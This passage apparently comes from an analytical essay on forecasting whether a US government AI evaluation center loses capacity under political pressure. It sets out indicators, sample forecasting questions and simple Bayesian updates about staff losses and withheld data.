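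Whether that 70% forecast failed depends on the definition of low capacity. If it means losing half of the skilled staff, there is no sign that this happened. If it means being too small to test every frontier model thoroughly, the center probably had low capacity before Trump took office. Unless an author sets the definition in advance, almost any outcome will seem to confirm the forecast.

One case should change the estimate only a little. Suppose the author's 70% estimate carries the same weight as ten earlier cases, seven of which ended in low capacity. Adding the American center as an eleventh case, one where capacity was not low, reduces the estimate to seven in eleven, or 64%. This one center is not enough reason to drop the link between politics and capacity, and CISA's loss of a third of its staff does not prove that link.

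The long search for a director fits Bednar's April 2025 warning about tighter control and hiring. But low pay and a hiring freeze would also make recruitment difficult, so the center's experience cannot show how much the tighter control contributed.

### Indicators and forecasting questions

A scenario is more useful if readers can tell, year by year, which version of it is coming true. The indicators below correspond to the five variables and political trajectory. The last column matters because a government that weakens an office often also controls the data that would reveal the weakening.

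| Indicator | What it tracks | Can the government withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Days without a permanent head | Independence | Hardly |
| Yearly departure rate of technical staff | Skill | Yes; figures for NIST are public, but the center's are not |
| Budget after inflation | Money | Partly; appropriations are public, but loans and transfers are harder to follow |
| Laws that require action on its results | Legal authority | No |
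| Share of completed evaluations it publishes | Publication | Yes, by hiding the total |
| Findings credited to it in companies' safety documents | Skill and access | Not directly, but companies can leave them out |
| V-Dem's measures of impartial administration and limits on the executive | Political trajectory | No |

Some of these measures already have values. As of November 8, 2026, the center had gone 111 days without a permanent head. It has published about half a dozen evaluations of named models, at most about 15% of the more than 40 it had completed by May. V-Dem's measures come from outside the government, but they arrive late; the scores for 2025 appeared in 2026. They also rest on experts' opinions, and an expert who reads about turmoil at a testing office may lower the country's score because of it. Using that score to explain the turmoil would then be circular.

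Forecasting questions should refer to "the center or its successor", because the name has changed twice. They also need a source that will still exist when the answer is due. Some examples:

- Will the center have a permanent director on June 30, 2027? An acting director does not count.
- Will Congress provide at least $20 million for the center for fiscal 2027?
- Will the center publish an evaluation of a named American model during 2027, including the number of attempts?
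- Will a law that establishes the center be in force by the end of 2027?
- Will more than half of the safety documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for new frontier models in 2027 credit the center with a specific finding?
- Will V-Dem's score for impartial public administration in the United States be lower for 2027 than for 2025?

Forecasters can estimate how closely oversight capacity is tied to political trajectory by answering questions in pairs. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that the center loses a quarter of its technical staff by the end of 2028 if V-Dem's measure of congressional limits on the president falls again, and then the chance if it doesn't. The difference between the two estimates is the number a scenario needs. If many forecasters answer, the variation in this difference shows how much they disagree about the link.

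A question about staff losses may have no public answer, so whoever writes it should say beforehand how it will be resolved if the government doesn't release the figure. Missing data can be weak evidence of decline. Suppose a government would withhold staff numbers 60% of the time if capacity were low and 30% of the time if it were adequate. A refusal would then raise the chance of low capacity from the earlier example's 42% to about 59% (0.42 × 0.60, divided by that plus 0.58 × 0.30). If the government would withhold the numbers equally often in both cases, a refusal isn't evidence of low capacity, and the forecaster should stay at 42%.
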